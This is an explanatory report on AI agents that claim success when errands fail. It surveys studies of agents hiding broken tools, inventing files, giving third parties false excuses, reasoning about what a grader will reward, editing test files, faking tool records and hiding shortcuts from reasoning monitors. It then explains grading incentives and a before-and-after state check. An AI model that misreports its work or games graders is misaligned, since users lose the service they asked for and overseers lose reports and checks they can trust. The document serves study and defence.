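When a tool fails, an agent can report the failure, find another way to do the job, or make up the tool's output. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents hide such failures by giving eleven models 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. In some tasks, the tool for reading files was broken. In others, the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent couldn't open it but could open a file with a similar name. In the rest, the agent had to download a document and use it, but it had no download tool, and in some cases the document didn't exist.

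GPT-5 judged whether each agent had disclosed the problem. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that its content was invented, even inside the file it had made up. The table shows how often agents didn't disclose the problem. For the similar file, it counts only runs in which the agent also used that file for its answer.

| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | Lowest | Highest |
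|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reading tool | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File without the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Unreadable file beside a similar one | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | 72.1% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| Document that doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

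Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. On average, they passed off an invented file as real in 45% of the runs where the document didn't exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but its rate was zero because it labelled them as synthetic in those runs. However, it failed to disclose the broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs.

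An invented detail is particularly hard to spot when a later step depends on it. If the agent can't open the user's contacts and guesses Sam's email address, "I emailed Sam" looks like a report of a real action, and the message will even appear in the sent-mail folder. The agent's log is more likely to show that the detail was invented. In one run that Guo and colleagues describe, the agent searched for a drug dose and its log read "Dose found: None", but it still gave a specific dose in its answer.

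The paper calls this behaviour "deception", but like Xu and colleagues, it defines the term only by comparing the final report with the record, without requiring intent. The rates also cover more than false completion claims, because they include agents that give an answer without mentioning the broken tool, which may only be an omission. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants do this.

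The wording of the request strongly affected how often failures went undisclosed. Many of the reading tasks told the agent to answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which leaves little room for admitting that it couldn't open the file. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. An assistant that must finish by choosing "success" or "fail" faces a milder version of this problem, since neither word describes a booking without a deposit.

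They also told the same three models not to guess or simulate results and to report problems promptly. In the reading tasks, this reduced concealment from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5 and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. Adding "tell me if any part of this doesn't work" to a request therefore seems worthwhile but may not be enough.

In slides for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a further experiment in which they gave agents a tool for reporting failure. Undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when agents had no download tool. An easy way to admit failure evidently helps much more when the failure stops the whole task than when the agent can carry on to the next step.

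### Part of the errand reported as the whole

The download tasks in that study had two parts, and the second gave the agent something else to report. When Guo and colleagues removed the second part, the share of runs in which the agent didn't mention the failed download fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 90% to 76% for Kimi K2, but hardly changed for GLM-4.5. The dinner errand has three parts, and the easiest, emailing the guests, comes last. An agent whose deposit payment failed could still finish with an accurate account of the emails and not mention the payment.

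Lists can be incomplete without looking incomplete. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis to list all the emails it had received in a 12-hour period. Jarvis listed six. When asked to check again, it listed 18 and explained the difference. (The paper's main point about this case is that Jarvis should not have shown the researcher any of the emails, since he wasn't its owner and some contained bank details.) The second request worked because Jarvis went back to the mailbox. Asking "Are you sure?" is much less useful if the agent answers from memory.

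An agent can also report an errand as finished when part of it is still running. One researcher asked Ash to keep updating the time recorded in a file and to watch for the file becoming out of date. Ash started two programs in the background and wrote "Setup Complete!" That was true, but neither program had a condition for stopping. On the dinner errand, a program left watching for free tables could book one after the user had made other plans.

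Email errands can go wrong in a similar way. When Shapira and colleagues first told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered, so they eventually restricted it to unread messages. If an agent did this with the three dinner guests, "I've emailed your guests" would be true, but each guest might have received the invitation five times.

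### Requests that are still waiting

Refunds and disputed payments often take weeks, and many of the steps are requests to someone else. An assistant can easily report a request as if it had already been granted. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes an errand made up almost entirely of such steps. Six assistants had to recover £350 for a cancelled train from London to Glasgow, but their user had missed the 28-day deadline for claims by a week. She told them to try everything, set a hard deadline of 4 January, and said she wouldn't do anything herself.

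The assistants could read the live web. Software intercepted all the messages they sent, and a language model replied as the train company, the bank and everyone else. Each run could last up to twelve simulated weeks. All six assistants asked the bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. The bank received 152 messages across the six runs but never opened a dispute, partly because the assistants couldn't pass its identity checks.

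Any of these assistants could therefore have truthfully written "I've asked your bank for a chargeback", but not "I've opened a dispute with your bank", although many users would barely notice the difference. The number of messages doesn't help either. Grok 4.7 sent 187 in 15 simulated days, including 50 to one member of parliament's office, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks.

Vals AI found false statements in messages the agents sent to third parties. The user's inbox contained an email from her mother, who was unwell and wanted a visit. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. The user had said only that she would be unavailable, but when the bank offered other ways to confirm her identity, Gemini 3.8 Flash said first that she was abroad and then that she was somewhere remote without a phone signal.

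If the train company had accepted Fable's explanation and paid, "I got your refund" would have been true. Checking the user's bank account would have confirmed it, and she might never have learned what the assistant had said in her name. The test covers one errand with an unusually insistent instruction, and apparently one run per assistant, so it isn't a good basis for ranking the assistants. But it shows that an assistant under pressure to complete an impossible errand may make false claims to people other than its user.

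Such errands may become more common as businesses restrict agents. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026), the airline announced the ban on 11 November, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) adds that the ban applies to unauthorised agents from other companies and also covers check-in and account changes. An agent that respects the ban has to tell its user it can't make the booking.

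### Claims passed from one agent to another

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes repeats its subagents' claims without checking them. Those agents work together on one task, but false claims can also spread between agents with no connection to each other. The day after Ash wiped its email set-up, it published an account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent, from outside the laboratory, then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The email was still in the mailbox, so this agent had recorded a deletion that never happened. Someone who found both posts might have taken them for two independent sources.

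An agent can mistake its own words for confirmation. In one test, an agent called Flux read its earlier Discord messages and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. The confusion lasted about six minutes. OpenClaw agents also keep notes in files that they can consult days later. If an agent misreads a restaurant's website on Tuesday and notes "table confirmed", it may rely on that note on Thursday without checking the site again. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the note is still asserted evidence, however often the agent reads it.

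### What users report

Press reports and public complaints show that some of these problems also occur outside experiments, but these anecdotes can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many successful errands went unreported. Most of the complaints about Instinct concern actions the user didn't want, not false claims about actions the user did want. Direct Message News mentions a man in Los Angeles who had to pay $200 after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his permission, and another user whose account with the booking service Resy was suspended after repeated reservation attempts. The AI Incident Database lists a report by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton that Instinct sent a harmless email from her account without her approval. None of these reports includes the assistant's closing message, so they don't show whether it described its actions accurately.

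*I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026) describes two weeks of using Muse for dozens of tasks, including groceries, meetings and dinner reservations. Tan calls it the most useful AI app he has tried. On one errand, Muse phoned his dental insurer, gave his member number, answered a security question, waited on hold and then connected him to a representative, so he could hear for himself that it had reached the insurer. When an agent phones a restaurant without connecting the user to the call, the user has to rely on the agent's account of what the restaurant agreed to, unless the restaurant sends a confirmation.

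## Why training leads agents to claim success, and attempts to correct it

When an errand fails, for example because a card is rejected, the agent may still report success partly because of how companies train the models. A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents (pretraining), and its developers then have it imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model attempts tasks, and a program, another model or a person scores each attempt. Training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones. If attempts that end in "All done" score well whether or not the restaurant has a reservation, then, although nobody intended it, the model will end more attempts that way.

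### When a false claim pays

Suppose a grader reads the closing message about the dinner but can't see the restaurant's booking system or the user's sent mail. An agent that emailed all three guests and an agent that forgot Sam can write the same message and get the same score. An agent that writes "I couldn't find Sam's address" will probably score lower than both. Over thousands of runs, this grader trains the model not to mention that it failed to email Sam.

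The effect is weaker if the grader sometimes catches false claims. Say an agent has failed the errand and can either claim success or admit the failure. A false claim earns 1 point if the grader misses it and costs c points if the grader detects it, which happens with probability d. An honest admission earns a points. On average, the false claim earns (1 − d) − dc, so it pays when:

(1 − d) − dc > a, or equivalently d < (1 − a) / (1 + c)

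With c = 0.5 and a = 0.5, claiming success pays until d passes one third. If the grader catches one false claim in four, claiming earns 0.625 on average, which beats the 0.5 for admitting. If it catches one in two, claiming earns only 0.25. Other scoring rules move the threshold a long way:

| Points for an admission (a) | Penalty for a detected false claim (c) | A false claim pays until the detection rate reaches |
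|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 13% |

The first row shows the simplest scoring rule, which gives one point for success and zero for anything else. Under this rule, an agent that has failed never lowers its score by claiming success.

Increasing the reward for admitting failure can teach an agent to give up. Suppose success earns 1 point and an admission of failure earns a. A proper attempt succeeds with probability p but loses k points, perhaps because the grader penalizes long runs. An agent that tries, and admits it when it fails, earns p + (1 − p)a − k on average. An agent that gives up immediately and admits it earns a. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if p(1 − a) > k. For an errand with p = 0.3 and k = 0.1, trying is worthwhile when a is 0.5 but not when a is 0.8. A developer would want to give a large reward for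 an admission only when the errand was impossible, so the grader has to be able to tell whether it was.

The model doesn't make any of these calculations. Also, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model does during training, so if the model never admits failure, the grader has no admissions to reward.

### Five possible explanations

Weak grading is one of several explanations for false claims, and they predict different things.

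| Explanation | How it would produce false claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent games a weak grader | A convincing report scores as well as a finished errand | False claims become rarer when the same model trains with a grader that sees the end state |
| The agent learned the wrong goal | In training, every errand it reported as done really was done, so nothing separated doing from claiming | False claims become rarer after training on errands that are too hard to finish, with the same grader |
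| One score covers the whole run | A good score for the booking also strengthens a false sentence about the emails | Scoring the report separately makes false claims rarer |
| Human raters prefer confident reports | Raters mark down a message that admits a gap | Raters who can't check the work prefer false reports, and training on their ratings produces more of them |
| The agent makes a mistake or loses track | It misreads a page or forgets an early step | It also reports failure after successes, and reminders reduce both errors |

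Smyth and colleagues suggest the first two causes as possible explanations for their file-review results, but did not test either. If the agent is gaming a weak grader, the grader did not distinguish between doing the work and claiming to have done it. If the agent learned the wrong goal, its claims matched its work during training, so even a perfect grader would have given the same scores. Several of these causes could operate in the same model.

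Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a formal framework for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If researchers applied it to false completion claims, they could compare the possible explanations quantitatively instead of judging them by plausibility.

### Evidence from o3

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported completing tasks that it hadn't completed, or invented past experiences. OpenAI explains in the card that models can pick up deception from text in pretraining, and that in reinforcement learning they may learn to "trick" fallible graders, because attempts that appear successful earn a high reward. Smyth and colleagues cite this as OpenAI's explanation for o3's false claims.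 OpenAI is a little more guarded in the card, where it lists possible causes and then gives o3 as an example, without describing an experiment that changed o3's graders. Its opinion still deserves some weight, because it knows how it trained o3.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, ran a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 released to the public.

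To test whether information about what the grader rewards changes a model's behavior, the researchers gave two copies of each checkpoint further training on made-up documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They did not state the grader's preference in the task because that might have alerted the model to a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed how a model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

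Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the task required. Each percentage below comes from about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

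The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. In one run, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the model's written reasoning included "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and concluded that the grader would not. The model then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

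To test whether later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better, Højmark and colleagues also used neutral preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents instead set users against leadership, the balance between the two changed much less. The growing sensitivity was thus mostly specific to the grader, although the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

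These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever the grader approves. Lost context can't easily explain them, because losing track of a promise wouldn't make a model break it nine times as often under one set of documents as under the other. But the study covers one training run of one model family, on short tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the models in other ways. It also measured broken promises and falsified reports, so it doesn't show how many false claims about bookings or emails have the same cause.

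### Apparent success on hard tasks

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws on Ryan Greenblatt's experience of using agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for long and difficult work. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loose instructions, it fairly consistently left parts out and then reported that it had finished. Its reports listed completed work at length, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned the missing parts vaguely or not at all. The agent tended to skip the trickier parts, where a failure would have been obvious.

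Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. On this account, the agent has picked up habits that scored well in training, such as skipping a part that might visibly fail and not mentioning it, and has no deliberate plan to deceive. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before reaching its context limit, the most text it can take in at once. Greenblatt suggests that training may have rewarded early finishes or penalised runs that hit the limit.

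Greenblatt raises most of the following objections to this argument. Many people, especially at AI companies, think current models do try to do what they should. Greenblatt's tasks push agents close to their limits, so the problems are probably less common in ordinary use. In many of the examples, it is unclear whether the agent was unwilling or unable to do the work. Some other users reported less overselling from OpenAI's Codex. Greenblatt's account is also based on one person's impressions, without a count of how often the agent reported accurately.

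When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically replied at once that it hadn't. This counts against lost context as the explanation, because the information needed for an honest report was evidently still available. It doesn't rule out a simpler mistake, since the question may have prompted the model to compare its work properly with the instructions for the first time. Either way, a user can ask the same question about the dinner with almost no effort.

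Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this behaviour would become much less common within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as current tasks are for current models. Greenblatt was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to check. The evidence so far is mixed in roughly this way, since Claude Fable 5 did well in Anthropic's own test but badly in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues.

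### Human raters and earlier training

The idea that raters encourage false reports predates today's agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Smyth and colleagues cite three studies of this method's weaknesses. Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that when raters see only part of what happened, the training can inflate their impression of success. Hosking and colleagues found in the same year that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual without making them so. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that the training can make a model better at convincing people without an equal gain in correctness. A rater who can't see the sent-mail folder may well prefer "All done!" to "I booked the table, but couldn't reach Sam."

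Results from older agents also suggest that recent reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. The AppWorld agents used models released before o3, and they too usually claimed success when they failed. They did so most often on easy tasks, whereas agents trying mainly to avoid laborious work should have made more false claims on hard ones.

Some habits may form before reinforcement learning. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns against applying it to other companies' models. If it holds for completion claims, a model might write "All done" partly because most of the examples it imitated ended in success. Better grading alone would then fix the problem more slowly,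 because it would have to undo an existing habit.

### Mistakes that need no reward

Some false claims look like plain errors. For example, the agent that logged itself out and then reported a successful login had no obvious reason to deceive anyone.

Smyth and colleagues describe a subtler error. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to approve the proof. When the model did so, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noticing the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The model seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. An agent that expects to see "confirmed" on a booking page might misread "request received" in the same way.

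However, error alone doesn't explain the file reviews well. Every set of files fitted within every model's context, so no agent had to drop any. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, whereas an agent that had lost count would be more likely to make that claim near the end. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. A better test would compare how often agents report failure after a success with how often they report success after a failure. If the rates were similar, carelessness would be the natural explanation. Xu and colleagues could have made this comparison, but they left false reports of failure out of their study.

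### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour in GPT-5 by giving the model tasks it couldn't fully complete and rewarding it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks that were too large or needed a network connection the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about. In terms of the illustration above, OpenAI raised *a* for tasks it knew to be impossible, which avoids rewarding agents for giving up on possible ones.

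The table shows how often OpenAI judged each model's answers deceptive. The GPT-5 figures are for the version that reasons before answering.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI also ran a monitor over a large sample of conversations representative of real use. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On conversations OpenAI had already labelled, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The flags cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so these percentages are not rates of false completion claims.

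This is a large improvement, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the impossible tasks. OpenAI's tests also closely resemble the training. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 still failed to disclose a broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs, compared with 11% in OpenAI's browsing test. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed answer format, which makes the two figures hard to compare, but the gap suggests that GPT-5's training to admit a broken tool didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

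A model that admits when a task is impossible may still be dishonest when that would serve a goal. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* tested whether models given a goal would report a false value. When the goal was strongly worded, GPT-5 did so in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo Research's tests. A personal assistant whose user insists on getting a refund whatever it takes faces a situation more like this test than like a broken browser.

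### What the GPT-5.6 results show

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models after introducing this training. In OverclaimBench, the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, these models left 219 reviews incomplete. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 106 of them (48.4%), didn't mention the gap in 99, and admitted it in only 14 (6.4%). The other nine models explicitly claimed a complete review slightly more often, in 54.6% of their incomplete reviews, but admitted the gap far more often, in 24.9%.

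These figures show that whatever training GPT-5.6 received didn't make it reliably honest about incomplete work, but they don't show that training on impossible tasks failed. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so nobody knows whether the rate would have been higher without that training. OpenAI may also have changed its training in other ways between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

The two situations also differ in what the agent has to notice. OpenAI's impossible tasks contain an obstacle, such as a browser that returns an error. Every file in OverclaimBench was readable, so an agent could leave a review unfinished without meeting one. A model could learn to report obstacles reliably without learning to compare its finished work with the request.

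A fair test would train two copies of one model, one with the impossible tasks and one without, then run both on errands with visible obstacles and errands that are merely long. It would also help to train a third copy on feasible but tedious errands and reward it for accurately reporting what it skipped.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) mentions further improvements to training, ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give a separate figure for false completion claims.

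### Rewarding a separate admission

The training on impossible tasks still requires the same closing message to look successful and be honest. OpenAI's "confessions" method, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes as a proof of concept, asks for the honest account in a separate message. After a version of GPT-5 answered, researchers asked it to list every requirement the answer should have met, how well it met them, and anything unclear in the request. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, another model then rewarded the confession for being complete and accurate. Admitting a failure in the confession can earn points without reducing the main answer's score, so the agent has less reason to hide the failure there.

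The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in only 4.4% of cases. In one example, the model was supposed to meet certain counts but instead added wrong numbers such as "(12)" to its sentences. It admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the counts.

However, when the judge of the main answers was weak, the model got better at tricking it, even as its confessions became more accurate. A user who saw only the main answer would therefore not benefit. An assistant using this method would have to show the user its confession, or at least withhold "All done" when the confession contradicts it.

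### Why penalising admissions is risky

Developers could also try to reduce false claims and shortcuts by penalising a model whenever its text mentions one. Shortcuts that get a good score without doing the task as intended are known as reward hacks. In a small Google training run that didn't contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacks accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too.

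*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

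The same thing could happen with closing messages. Suppose a grader deducts points whenever a message about the dinner mentions a problem. The agent can avoid the deduction by solving the problem or by leaving it out, and leaving it out always works. In the illustration, this grader makes the score for an admission, a, negative. With a = −0.2 and c = 0.5, a false claim scores better on average than an admission until the grader catches 80% of false claims, compared with 33% when an admission earned half a point. A customer-satisfaction score could easily have this effect unintentionally, because until users find out that the table wasn't booked, they are more pleased with "All done" than with "I couldn't book the table".

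Penalising *false* claims is safer, but it depends on detecting them. If a grader catches only clumsy false claims, training will reduce those and leave the convincing ones. If the model also stops writing down what it skipped, people who later check its record lose evidence. This is a concern for newer models even without such a penalty, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

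### Rewards based on the end state

A grader that checks the end state can ignore the agent's closing message. In a simulated restaurant, a program can look up whether a reservation for four exists on Friday at 7 pm, whether the deposit was at most £20, and whether three emails went to the right addresses. The message can't change these facts, so false claims no longer help the agent's score.

This alone doesn't make the agent honest, though. If the grader checks only the end state, an agent that fails gets the same score whether it admits the failure or writes "All done". Nothing in the reward favours the honest message, and a habit of claiming success that the model already had could survive. The grader therefore also needs to compare the message with the end state. It could score each of the four combinations of execution and report described earlier:

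| What happened | What the agent reported | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Completed | 1 |
| Completed | Not completed | Slightly less than 1 |
| Not completed | Not completed | a |
| Not completed | Completed | −c |

If the program detects every failure, d is 1 and a false claim always earns −c. Even a small reward for admitting the failure then makes honesty the better option.

Real checks are less complete than that. Two models that Redwood Research had trained separately and shared with Højmark and colleagues show one way they can fail. The models were rewarded on coding tasks when their solutions passed automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files. In the coding-style experiment described above, the effect of the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. A program that checks the outcome is therefore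 safe only if the agent can't alter the program or the data it reads. For example, an agent that can write to the calendar should get no reward for an entry there that reads "dinner, confirmed".

Agents may also tamper with the records of what they did. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool commands. A grader learns more from an agent's records than from its final message alone, but it should get those records from software that the agent can't edit.

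Even a grader that examines the whole run can return a single score, so a good booking can outweigh a false sentence about the emails. Scoring each claim separately would avoid this, but someone has to specify what makes each claim true, including claims about actions such as "I phoned the restaurant", which leave no trace in a reservation system. An end-state check would also miss false statements to third parties, such as the false excuse in the train-refund test.

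Developers can check end states fairly easily in simulations, where they control both the restaurant's database and the user's mailbox. They usually can't for real errands, so the honesty an agent learns in simulation has to carry over. Results from Højmark and colleagues give some reason for concern. Their late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it when it had learned the opposite. An agent like that might report accurately when it expects a check, but less accurately on a real booking that it expects nobody to look up.

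## Comparing accounts before and after an errand

On a real errand, a checking program can do part of what a grader does in a simulation. It records what the accounts hold before the agent starts and again afterwards, then lists the differences in a state diff. The diff doesn't depend on the agent's closing message, so if the agent says it sent an email but didn't, the email will be absent from the diff.

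The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down what the errand should change and what must stay the same.
2. Save the relevant records from each account.
3. Let the agent run the errand.
4. Save the same records again.
5. List every record that is new, missing or different.
6. Test this list against the expected change.
7. Look for anything on the list that the expected change doesn't explain.

### Writing down the expected change

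The expected result should be written before the agent starts, because someone who writes it afterwards, with the agent's closing message in front of them, may copy the agent's mistakes into it. Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user asks the agent to book dinner with Sam, Priya and Leo that Friday at a restaurant called Luca's. The user has also told the agent to put every booking in the calendar.

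| Account | Expected change | What the errand must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant's bookings | One new reservation in the user's name, for four people, on Friday 11 December at 7 pm | Change or cancel the user's other reservations |
| Bank | One new payment to Luca's, of at most £20 | Make any other payment |
| Sent mail | Sam, Priya and Leo each get one message with the right restaurant, date and time | Email anyone else |
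| Calendar | One new entry for dinner on Friday 11 December at 7 pm | Move or delete existing entries |

These conditions describe results, so the agent can send one email to all three guests or three separate ones. Good runs fail when an expectation is too narrow. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes customer-service tests in which the written criteria allowed an alternative solution, but the database check failed any run that changed the data.

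The request alone often doesn't contain enough information to fill in the table. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts tasks from AppWorld, the simulated set of personal apps, so that the agent has to ask a simulated user for something. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had the missing information from the start, but only 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. A table based only on the request would have the same gaps. The table also has to be updated if the user agrees to a change. If Luca's is full at 7 pm and the user agrees to 7.30, the expected time should become 7.30 because the user agreed to it, not because the agent reported it.

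### Saving the records and listing the differences

After a successful run, the calendar has one more entry than before.

| Calendar entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist, Thursday 10 December, 9 am | Yes | Yes |
| Dinner at Luca's, Friday 11 December, 7 pm | No | Yes |

In the sent-mail folder, the checker needs the recipients and text of any new message.

| Sent message | Before | After |
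|---|---|---|
| To the landlord, about the boiler | Yes | Yes |
| To Sam, Priya and Leo: "Luca's, Friday 11 December, 7 pm" | No | Yes |

The bank statement shows who received money and how much, but usually not which booking it was for.

| Payment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| £42.10 to a supermarket | Yes | Yes |
| £15.00 to Luca's | No | Yes |

The restaurant's own record is the one that decides whether the party gets a table.

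| Reservation in the user's name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, Friday 11 December, 7 pm | No | Yes |

A program can compute the diff if every record has a fixed identifier, as calendar entries and emails normally do. Let B be the set of records before the run and A the set after it. Then:

- a record is *added* if its identifier is in A but not in B;
- a record is *deleted* if its identifier is in B but not in A;
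- a record is *changed* if its identifier is in both but its contents differ.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses these three categories to test agents on copies of Google Calendar, the chat service Slack and two other office services. Each expectation specifies the type of change, the kind of record, what the record must contain and how many such changes there should be. The expectation for the dinner entry would be "added, calendar entry, Friday 11 December at 7 pm, exactly one".

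The checker also needs to save the right copy of the data. When the agent Ash wiped its own email set-up, the email it was supposed to delete stayed on the provider's server. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, includes an instruction for the agent to check a change where another app or person would read it, instead of rereading the database row it has just written. For the calendar, this means reading the version that the user's other devices receive.

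### A run that looks finished

Suppose the agent writes, "All done! Your table for four at Luca's is booked for Friday at 7 pm. I paid the £15 deposit and emailed your guests." The diff contains four changes.

| Change | Comparison with the expectation |
|---|---|
| New reservation at Luca's for four people, Friday 18 December, 7 pm | Wrong date |
| New payment of £15.00 to Luca's | As expected |
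| New message to Priya and Leo: "Luca's, Friday 18 December, 7 pm" | Wrong date, and nothing to Sam |
| New calendar entry: dinner at Luca's, Friday 18 December, 7 pm | Wrong date |

The closing message sounds right because 18 December is also a Friday. The agent used the same wrong date in the reservation, the email and the calendar, so a user who compared the calendar with the email would find no conflict. The user would find the mistake by comparing either one with the expectation.

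Sam's missing email doesn't appear in the diff, because a diff lists only what changed. A user skimming the four changes could easily fail to notice that the email is missing. The checker finds the omission only by going through the expectation line by line and looking for a change that matches each line.

The expectation also needs exact details. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test of agents on routine office and personal tasks, published in June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Some agents guessed a colleague's email address instead of looking it up, and got the part after the @ wrong. One agent wrote that it had attached the employee handbook to an email that had no attachment. Checking only for "an email to Maria" could miss the wrong address, and checking only the text of the email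 would not reveal that the handbook was missing.

### How test environments compare states

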